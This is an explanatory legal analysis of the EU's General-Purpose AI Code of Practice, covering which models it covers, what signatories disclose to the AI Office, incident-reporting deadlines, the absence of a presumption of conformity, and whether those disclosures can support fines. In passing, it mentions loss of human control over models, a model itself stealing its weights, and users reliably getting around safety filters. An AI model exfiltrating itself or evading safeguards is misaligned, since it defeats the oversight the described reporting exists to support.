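# Can information given to the EU AI Office under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice be used to fine the companies that gave it?

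## What is the Code of Practice, and who can fine whom?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. It dates from 10 July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to tell the European Commission's AI Office how they assess the risks of their most advanced models, and to report serious incidents. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as amended in 2026), which is binding, sets out developers' duties in broad terms, and the Code describes in detail how to meet them. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine any developer that breaks the Act.

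### Which models, and which duties

The rules apply to general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath products such as chatbots and coding assistants. To meet the legal definition, a model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many other products. Because these qualities can't be measured directly, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). That is about what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, a low bar by current standards. The definition can still exclude a narrow model above this threshold or include a versatile one below it.

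A much smaller class of models carries "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Under Article 51 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text with the 2026 amendments, a model can enter this class in two ways. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. The second is by a Commission decision, made on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A company whose model passes the compute threshold, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk, but the extra duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the argument.

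Few companies train models at that scale. In an older set of answers, the European Commission estimated that a training run at the threshold would cost tens of millions and referred to a handful of developers. In July 2025, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the class.

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Fine-tuning somebody else's model does not usually make a company a provider, because under the Commission's guidelines the fine-tuning must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

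Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must supply a second set of documentation to companies that want to build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

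Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

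Every provider in this class therefore has a legal duty to report incidents, whether or not it has signed the Code. But Article 55 does not require providers to submit risk assessments without being asked. Signatories do so because of the Code, in a general safety framework and a report on each model.

### The AI Office and the Commission

The AI Office is legally part of the European Commission, not a separate regulator. Article 3(47) of the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, provided for in a Commission decision of 24 January 2024, and says that references to the AI Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". So a company that reports an incident to the AI Office under Article 55 has, in law, reported it to the Commission, which may fine providers of general-purpose models under Article 101. The Office's staff read the reports and investigate, and any decision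 to fine is issued in the Commission's name.

The AI Office enforces the AI Act for general-purpose AI models and for systems that a provider builds on its own model, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities enforce it for most other AI products. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, assist the Office. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days before the new powers took effect.

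A unit of that size will depend heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, several campaign groups, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, argued that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office also runs a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with model providers, and a channel through which businesses that build on a model can report its provider. But neither is likely to yield anything as detailed as a company's account of its own model.

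### Who wrote the Code, and who signed it

The Code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, all independent experts, drafted the text. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model developers, small businesses, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, noted that the Code was due in May 2025. It came out late, only three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed the Code as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply.

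The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are open to all providers and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security Chapter, by far the longest, corresponds to Article 55 and matters only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. The dispute over fines is almost entirely about this chapter, because companies that follow it write down what could go wrong with their models and send this to the AI Office.

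Providers that sign the Code signal that they intend to adhere to it, according to the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Articles 53 and 55 allow a provider to "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is available. A provider that adheres to neither a code nor a standard has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Commission told companies that the Code would mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than demonstrating compliance in other ways.

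Most of the big developers signed the Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 full signatories and gave no reason for the drop. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias and WRITER. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, were not on the list.

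xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed the Safety and Security Chapter alone. It has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. For the purposes of safety disclosures, though, it stands where OpenAI or Google stands.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, saying the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties" and contains measures that go far beyond the scope of the Act (Euronews, 2025). Some later headlines about Meta signing an EU code refer to the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a separate document on labelling images, video and text that the company signed in July 2026 (PPC Land, 2026).

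Although Meta did not sign the Code, Articles 53 and 55 of the Act apply to its models as they do to any other company's, and it faces the same maximum fine. It did avoid the regular safety disclosures that the Code requires. If the Commission can use those disclosures against the companies that make them, staying out may have been a sound legal decision, and the companies that cooperated most will have given the Commission the most material.

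### When the duties and the powers began

Providers have had to comply with these duties since 2 August 2025 for models they placed on the market from that day on. They have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The powers to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) attributes the 2025 start date to Article 113(b) of the Act and the later deadline for older models to Article 111(3).

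The 2026 amendments did not change the dates for general-purpose models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out on its blog, WSGR Data Advisor. They did delay the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those built into regulated products.

A company can therefore be fined over one model before it has to comply for another. Suppose a company released one model in May 2025 and a second in October 2025. In December 2026, the Commission can investigate and fine the company over the October model, but the company has until August 2027 to comply for the May model.

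In its answers on the start of enforcement, the European Commission confirmed that the AI Office had been receiving information since 2025 and had held "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges about how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. The Office gained the power to fine providers a year after their duties began, and by then it already had a year's worth of material from them.

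### How large a fine can be

Article 101 caps a fine at 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore EUR 15 million for providers with turnover up to EUR 500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling of the fine | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
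|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 200 million | EUR 6 million | EUR 15 million | 7.5% |
| EUR 500 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million | 3% |
| EUR 20 billion | EUR 600 million | EUR 600 million | 3% |

For companies with annual turnover below EUR 500 million, the maximum fine is the fixed sum, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. Above that threshold, the maximum rises with turnover and has no upper limit. Turnover is counted worldwide and includes revenue unrelated to AI or Europe. For example, PPC Land reported Meta's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 as $56.31 billion. Three percent of that is about $1.7 billion, and the law uses turnover for a full year.

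These are maximums, and Article 101 allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The provider must have infringed the Act itself or failed to cooperate with the Commission's formal powers, for example by giving misleading information. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself a ground for a fine. But when the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account commitments the provider made under a code of practice, as well as the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Before deciding, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

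The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents, according to a story from the news outlet Rapporteur cited in Uuk's newsletter. Both companies have signed the Code, and both must send the AI Office incident reports in any case. The AI Office receives their safety disclosures, but it also investigates the companies and prepares any fine. The question is whether it may use those disclosures as evidence against them.

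## What information do signatories give the AI Office, and when?

Companies that have signed the Safety and Security Chapter send the AI Office three kinds of document without being asked: a general Framework for managing the risks of their models, a Model Report on each model they release in the EU, and a serious incident report whenever a model may have contributed to serious harm. They also keep technical records, which they hand over only if the AI Office asks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the contents and deadlines in ten Commitments, divided into numbered Measures.

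### The Framework

The Framework sets out a company's own rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop, use or sell. Its central part, under Measure 1.1, is a set of "acceptance criteria" for judging whether a risk is acceptable. These are usually measurable levels of capability, called tiers. For example, a company might set a tier for models that can find and exploit software flaws without human help. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do now. The company must justify its tiers and outline the safeguards each would require.

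Every signatory must set tiers for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the signatory must state its assumptions.

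The rest of the Framework covers who in the company is responsible for which risks, when the company runs extra tests during development, whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions, and how it updates the document. An outline by METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, also has headings for incident response and record keeping.

Article 55 of the Act does not set an acceptable level of risk. The company chose and justified the thresholds in its Framework, and an investigator could compare them with what the company later did.

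The company must approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies as a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access, so the Office should normally have the Framework about a week before the launch. The same five-day deadline applies to updates, and each update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why.

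At least once a year after a release, the company must also assess whether the Framework is still adequate and whether it has been following it. Under Measure 1.3, the assessment must list every instance of non-adherence since the last one, with the reasons, which would be very useful to an enforcer. But Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the AI Office only the Framework and its updates, so it does not have to send the assessment unprompted. The AI Office would have to ask for it or infer the problems from the changelog.

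### The Model Report

In the Model Report, a company applies its Framework to a particular model. Measure 4.2 allows a company to go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, so every company will argue in its Model Report that the model is safe enough. An enforcer would learn more from the supporting details the company has to give than from that conclusion.

Measure 7.2 requires "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable. The company has to explain its safety margin, which allows for flawed tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. It also has to name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a company might write that its model's cyber risk is acceptable as long as its filters block nearly all requests for help with attacks. If users then find a reliable way around the filters, the company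 has already stated in writing that its justification for the release depended on them. The Model Report must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

The company also estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, either in words such as "moderate" or in figures. Under Measure 7.3, it reports these estimates along with all the evaluation results relevant to them. It explains how it ran and scored each test, and attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if the AI Office asks. The Office can use these samples to form its own view of a result without having to rely on the company's summary.

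The company must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to those of the "fully elicited" model, from which testers have drawn out as much capability as they can. If the gap is large, the safety case depends heavily on the safeguards. The company must describe what the safeguards do and what their limitations are. It must also say which attackers its security measures are meant to keep out, and justify any departure from the measures listed in the chapter's appendix. A company that reports all this honestly tells the AI Office about its known weaknesses.

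A signatory has to let qualified independent evaluators test its model, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment or the signatory searched early for evaluators and found nobody suitable. Any available reports by these evaluators go into the Model Report, subject to existing confidentiality obligations, and the signatory doesn't have to endorse them. If no independent evaluator was involved, the signatory has to explain why.

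A signatory must also describe the access and resources its evaluators had, or have the evaluators report this to the AI Office directly. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. If an evaluator had only a week, the AI Office would know, and that could count against the company even if the evaluator found nothing alarming.

The remaining contents are more descriptive and include the model's training method, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts), the principles it is meant to follow, and how the company expects to develop it over the next six months. The company must also report developments that change the wider risks, such as the model's written reasoning becoming harder for humans to read.

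#### Deadlines and redactions

The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must then send an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for proceeding, including its argument that the model is safe, and describe how the wider risk picture has changed. The test results and the description of safeguards can wait for the full report.

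Companies may redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it, so they can't remove trade secrets. The summaries they publish under Measure 10.2, however, may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Small and mid-sized companies may give less detail in the Model Report, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary.

A company has to update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification in it has been "materially undermined". A serious incident, or a near miss that could have become one, can provide such grounds. It can involve the company's own model or a similar one, so an accident at a competitor may be enough. For its most capable models on the market, the company must in any case send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the company will release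 a more capable one within a month, or the model counts as no riskier than one it has already assessed. The company must send each update within five business days of approving it. If a deliberate change to a model, such as further training, calls for an update, the company must finish the update before it puts the changed version on the market.

The timetable depends on a model being released in the EU. A company does not need a separate Model Report for a model it uses only internally, but its Framework must take that model into account.

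### Serious incident reports

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users, and companies that build on their models, about any channels for reporting an incident to the signatory or to the AI Office, so the Office may hear about an incident before the signatory reports it.

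The deadline for the initial report under Measure 9.3 depends on the type of harm.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, by outsiders or by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

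*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, gives the same range of 2 to 15 days but attributes the differences to the severity of the incident. Severity only roughly explains the deadlines, since a company has ten days to report a death but five to report a cyberattack.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm is enough. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report. Companies will often have to report before they understand what happened, and they may leave gaps in the report if they point them out.

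The initial report covers seven points:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm and the people affected
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the material available on the model's role
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

The company can provide two further items later. One is a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any pattern in its monitoring data, such as near misses, that it can reasonably connect to the incident. These are probably the most damaging parts of the file. If the company had seen several similar near misses, the obvious question would be why it hadn't acted on them.

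Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks, adding the missing points as they become available. The final report must contain all nine points and is due within 60 days of the incident being resolved. Samwald and colleagues count an incident as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks.

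Suppose a company learns on 1 March that attackers used its model to break into a bank's network. Its initial report is due by 6 March. If it files on that day, an intermediate report is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, its final report is due by 19 June.

Companies may redact incident reports only as far as other EU law requires, which presumably covers personal data about victims. Measure 9.4 requires them to keep all relevant documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. Under the chapter's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies and outside experts have since argued over which events count as serious incidents.

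### Records that the AI Office has to ask for

Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into AI systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety measures. Companies must keep these descriptions for at least ten years after the model's release. On some points, the descriptions must be more detailed than the Model Report, which needs only a high-level description of the architecture.

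The same Measure requires companies to keep track of their key decisions in assessing and reducing risk. If a company relies on a particular method as best practice or state of the art, it must also record why. It can keep these records in different places and compile them only when the AI Office asks. These internal records may well be franker than a Model Report that several departments have approved. Their stated purpose is to show that the company has followed the chapter, but they would also reveal any failures to comply.

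Under the Transparency Chapter, companies give the AI Office information only when it asks. Companies that sign the chapter must document each general-purpose model by the time they release it, and they can use a standard template, the *Model Documentation Form*. Most entries are short technical descriptions that cover the model's size, intended uses, training process and energy consumption, where the training data came from, and what the company did to detect illegal content in it.

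An enforcer would probably look first at the computing power used for training, which the company must state to at least two significant figures. That figure shows whether the model is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the duties in Article 55. The entries on data could matter in a case about copyright or the training summary. The form has no fields for risk estimates or for the reasons for releasing a model.

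Signatories proactively give part of the form to companies that build on the model. The AI Office gets its part only if it makes a request, which must state its legal basis and purpose and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the Office's tasks at that moment. The form contains no permission to redact those items. Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), the company must answer within the period set in the request. It keeps earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release as "evidence of compliance with obligations in the AI Act".

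### What the Act requires and what only the Code requires

The table below sorts this information by the source of the duty and by whether the AI Office has to ask for it. The labels in the first column are shorthand and do not come from the law.

| Class | Source of the duty | Main contents | When the AI Office gets it | Does it bind non-signatories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Article 55(1)(c) of the Act | Relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Unprompted, "without undue delay" | Yes |
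| Records on request | Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI of the Act | Technical documentation, including evaluation results for systemic-risk models | When it asks | Yes |
| Code disclosures | Commitments 1 and 7 of the Safety and Security Chapter | Frameworks and Model Reports | Unprompted, at fixed times | No |

The table leaves out the mandatory notification that a model has reached the systemic-risk class, because that notification doesn't describe how the company manages risk.

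The Act makes incident reports mandatory, but the Code supplies most of the detail. Article 55(1)(c), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains no deadlines in days and no list of what a report must include. A signatory that files on day seven when the Code's deadline is day five has missed a commitment under the Code, but it has broken the Act only if the delay was "undue". It is also debatable how much of the Code's list of contents counts as "relevant information" under the Act. A root cause analysis almost certainly counts, since a company can hardly propose corrective measures without knowing what went wrong. Data on near misses that harmed nobody are less certain to count.

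Test results fall into two of the classes. Signatories send them in their Model Reports, but Annex XI of the EU AI Act also requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to document its evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, its adversarial testing. The AI Office could therefore request test results from Meta, which did not sign the Code. A company that signs gives the Office its results earlier and in a form that is easier to use, but the Office could eventually have obtained them even if the company had not signed.

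The Code is the reason signatories write down their own judgement of their risks and send it to the AI Office. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not mention documenting the assessment, whereas the provisions on adversarial testing and serious incidents do mention documentation. Annex XI does not list the risk estimates, acceptance thresholds, forecasts or reasons for a release that signatories send. A company outside the Code still has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which will be hard without writing down some of its reasoning. But it can choose the form and level of detail, and it has no fixed deadline at launch for giving the document to the AI Office.

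The records of key decisions under Measure 10.1 fall between the classes. Companies keep them because of the Code, but hand them over only if the AI Office asks for them. For the question of fines, this makes them closer to the records on request.

The 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change Articles 53 and 55 or Annex XI, but they added a separate duty to report incidents. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk AI systems that the AI Office supervises must report serious incidents with those systems to the Office. These systems can include certain products that a developer builds on its own model, so a developer could have to report on both the model and the product.

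The difference between sending a document and keeping it ready mattered most in the first year, when the Commission could not yet use its power to request information, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. During that year, a company outside the Code could choose whether to share its technical documentation, but signatories that released a new systemic-risk model had committed to sending their Framework and an almost unredacted account of the model's risks.

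## Does signing the Code create a presumption of conformity?

No, the Commission doesn't have to treat a company as compliant with the AI Act because it signed the Code, or even because it did everything in the Code. A signatory may still use the Code to show that it complies. Some summaries suggest otherwise. RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* (2025), a law firm's note for clients, says that providers who sign the Code and comply with it "will be deemed to comply" with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says EU regulators "will assume" the same.

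If a company proves that it followed a recognised standard, a presumption of conformity requires the authority to treat the company as compliant unless someone shows the contrary. Suppose the Commission suspects that a company tested its model too little. With a presumption, the company could show that its tests met the standard, and the Commission would then have to prove that they still fell short of the law. Without one, adherence to a code is evidence in the company's favour, which the Commission weighs against everything else it knows.

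### Codes and standards in the Act

The AI Act deals with this in two almost identical paragraphs: Article 53(4), which applies to the documentation and copyright duties of all providers, and Article 55(2), which applies to the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Each has three sentences; myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces those of Article 55(2). The first sentence allows providers to rely on a code. The second grants "the presumption of conformity" to providers that comply with a European harmonised standard, as far as the standard covers their duties. The third requires all other providers to show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

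The legislators included the presumption in the sentence about standards but left it out of the adjacent sentence about codes. This is unlikely to be an oversight, especially as they did it twice. Recital 117, which explains these rules in the Act's preamble, makes the same distinction. In the wording given in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, providers should be able to "rely on" codes, while the presumption comes from a harmonised standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable.

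A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40(1), quoted in DATUREX's *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, it creates a presumption of conformity only once its reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025), the AI Office may take other technical standards into account when it assesses compliance. Following those standards is ordinary evidence of compliance and doesn't create a presumption.

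No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet, so for now no developer can claim a presumption of conformity for its general-purpose models, whether or not it has signed the Code. The 2026 amendments did little to bring such a standard closer. They added a duty in Article 40(2) for the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but it concerns the rules for high-risk systems in Chapter III, and the duties of model providers are in Chapter V.

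Under Objective A of the Code, as Samwald and colleagues worded it, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". This disclaimer is consistent with a weak presumption of conformity, because a presumption that the Commission can rebut is not conclusive evidence either. It therefore doesn't prove that there is no presumption, although people often quote it as proof. In any case, the independent experts who drafted the Code had no power to create a legal presumption or to rule one out.

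The EU institutions' own statements are better evidence. In its guidelines, the European Commission wrote that standards grant a presumption of conformity, "as opposed to adherence to a code of practice". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But in July 2026 the Parliament and the Council took the same position in Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation, writing that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital can't override an article, but this one agrees with the articles, so a company that asked the Court to find a presumption would have to argue against both.

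### What the adequacy assessments did

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties for model providers took effect, the Commission published its opinion that the Code was adequate. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the opinion left a separate assessment to the AI Board and kept the Code open to monitoring and adaptation. The Board also confirmed the Code.

Under Article 56(6), the Commission and the Board assessed whether the Code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. They did not assess Google or Mistral AI, so their approval of the Code does not show whether either company follows it.

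The assessment still has legal weight. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers can use a code to demonstrate compliance if it has passed this assessment, so a signature would have been much less useful without it. The Commission would also struggle to argue that a company broke Article 55 by doing exactly what the Code asks, because it has already concluded that the Code covers the duties in that article. It could still try, for instance if a risk appeared that nobody had in mind in 2025. But it would probably do better to revise its assessment first, since Article 56(6) requires it to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives.

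#### Approval by implementing act

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) gave the Commission a second, more formal way to approve a code. It could do so "by way of an implementing act" and give the code "general validity within the Union" (older text on artificialintelligenceact.eu). An implementing act is a binding legal measure, and the Commission would have had to submit the draft to a committee of member-state representatives. The Act never defined "general validity", but it might have meant that even companies that had refused to sign the Code would be judged against it.

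Several lawyers expected this step or thought it had already happened. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, DLA Piper, 2025) predicted approval by implementing act. *EU AI Act* (Latham & Watkins, 2025) said that the Code had acquired general validity through its endorsement in August. This was wrong because the endorsement consisted of adequacy assessments, and under the old Article 56(6) only an implementing act could give the Code general validity.

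The 2026 amendments removed the second procedure. According to Recital 41 of the amending regulation, codes have so little legal effect that the Commission did not strictly need to approve them by implementing act. Recital 117 of the original Act still describes the old power because the amendments changed only the article. The amendments also moved the assessment in the first procedure from the AI Office and the Board to the Commission, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

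The deletion leaves an odd word behind. The third sentence of Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although Article 56 no longer provides for approval. Read strictly, the sentence would put every signatory in the same position as Meta, because there would be no approved code for anyone to adhere to. The Commission had avoided this result in its guidelines by treating a code "assessed as adequate" as sufficient. Recital 41 now supports that reading, as it confirms that providers should be able to rely on codes that have passed the adequacy assessment. (It cites "Article 54(2)" for this, evidently a slip for Article 55(2).)

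### Is there a presumption in practice?

RPC's phrase "deemed to comply" is wrong as a statement of law but has some merit as a prediction of enforcement. The Commission has concluded that the Code covers the legal duties. It calls adherence "a straightforward way of demonstrating compliance" and has announced that it will concentrate on checking whether signatories keep to the Code. If officials find that a company has done everything it promised, they have little reason to investigate further. Latham & Watkins also expected any proceedings against signatories to focus on whether their measures meet the Code's requirements. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the think tank interface, adds that other ways of demonstrating compliance may attract more scrutiny, which makes the Code the practical choice for most providers.

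All of this concerns how officials are likely to behave, so a company facing a fine could not cite it in court to make the Commission disprove its compliance. Other law firms were therefore more cautious. DLA Piper's lawyers told clients that adherence brings no "legal presumption of conformity", and Latham & Watkins warned that following the Code does not exclude a fine. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) went further and denied that the Code provides legal certainty. The Commission promised only *more* certainty than other methods offer, which can be true even if the certainty is far from complete.

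RPC's version also applies only to companies that sign the Code *and comply with it*. Even if the courts accepted such a presumption, it would not help a company whose own Model Report showed that it had skipped a required test. The disclosures most likely to appear in a case against a signatory are the ones that show a shortfall, and those would defeat the presumption as well as support the case.

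A company also can't be sure of complying with the Code by ticking off its Measures. Under the recitals of the safety chapter, signatories accept that the commitments must be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. They also accept that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art. For example, a company could include a risk tier for cyberattacks in its Framework, as the Code requires, but set it so high that no model will reach it for years. That would satisfy a literal reading of the Code but almost certainly not a purposive one. As the state of the art advances, what counts as adherence can also change without any change in the Code's wording.

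### Breaking the Code and breaking the Act

The Code "does not impose obligations", according to the European Commission's questions and answers, so missing a commitment can lead to a fine only if it also breaches the Act. Some commitments correspond to the Act's obligations much more closely than others. The table gives four invented cases.

| What the company did | Under the Code | Under the Act |
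|---|---|---|
| Approved its Framework ten days before launch | Missed the two-week deadline in Measure 1.1 | Probably no breach, as Article 55 has no such deadline |
| Released a model without a safeguard that its Framework called for | Failed to implement the Framework under Measure 1.2 | A breach of Article 55(1)(b) if the remaining safeguards did not mitigate the risk adequately |
| Did no adversarial testing | Fell short of Commitment 3 on risk analysis | A breach of Article 55(1)(a), which requires such testing |
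| Never reported that intruders had stolen the model's weights | Broke Commitment 9 on incident reporting | A breach of Article 55(1)(c), as the AI Office interprets it |

The first case is a lapse in paperwork, and the third would be an infringement even without the Code. The fourth involves stolen weights, which the Act doesn't mention. But the Commission's guidelines set out the AI Office's view that the duty to report serious incidents covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters. A company could contest that view in court.

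The second case is the hardest and probably the most realistic. Suppose a company commits in its Framework to giving any model above a certain level of hacking ability both a filter on dangerous requests and a system for monitoring suspicious accounts. It then releases such a model with only the filter. In its next annual assessment, the company records this as non-adherence, as Measure 1.3 requires, and the AI Office obtains the document.

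The Commission now has good evidence that the company did not follow the Code. To fine it, the Commission must also show that the company breached Article 55(1)(b) by failing to mitigate a systemic risk, and that it did so at least negligently. The company can reply that the filter worked so well that monitoring would have added nothing. It could cite a recital of the safety chapter under which companies that achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means deserve recognition for advancing the state of the art. It would need test results to back this up.

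The company's difficulty would be that it had already decided, and justified in writing, that a model this capable needed both safeguards. Article 55(1)(b) doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough, so the Commission has to take a standard from elsewhere. The Code is an obvious choice, since the Commission and the Board consider it adequate and most of the leading Western developers have signed it. The company's own Framework is even better, because it is specific to the model and the company wrote it. Both documents would also help the Commission show negligence, since a company that has promised to take a precaution can hardly claim that it was unaware of it.

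The Commission may also rely on its own insistence that the Code does not go beyond the Act. If the Code only spells out existing duties, a missed commitment looks like a missed duty. A signatory would have to answer that the Code describes one way of meeting the duty and that the law allows others. This is a good answer because Articles 53 and 55 expressly provide for "alternative adequate means", a phrase that would have no function if every departure from the Code were an infringement. A signatory could add that some of the Code's details exceed what the Act requires, though this was one of Meta's arguments for not signing.

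Signatories have little basis to object when the AI Office considers the Code in assessing compliance. Objective B of the Code is "to enable the AI Office to assess compliance" of the providers who rely on it. The Commission's guidelines likewise treat checking adherence to the Code as part of the AI Office's task of monitoring compliance with the Act under Article 89(1). Nothing in the Code suggests that reports made under it are unrelated to compliance, though the law on confidentiality or self-incrimination could still limit the use of particular documents.

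### Companies that did not sign

According to the Commission's guidelines, a company that hasn't signed the Code will have to report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about what it does. The Office expects all providers of systemic-risk models, including non-signatories, to report proactively, but the guidelines can't make this a legal duty for non-signatories.

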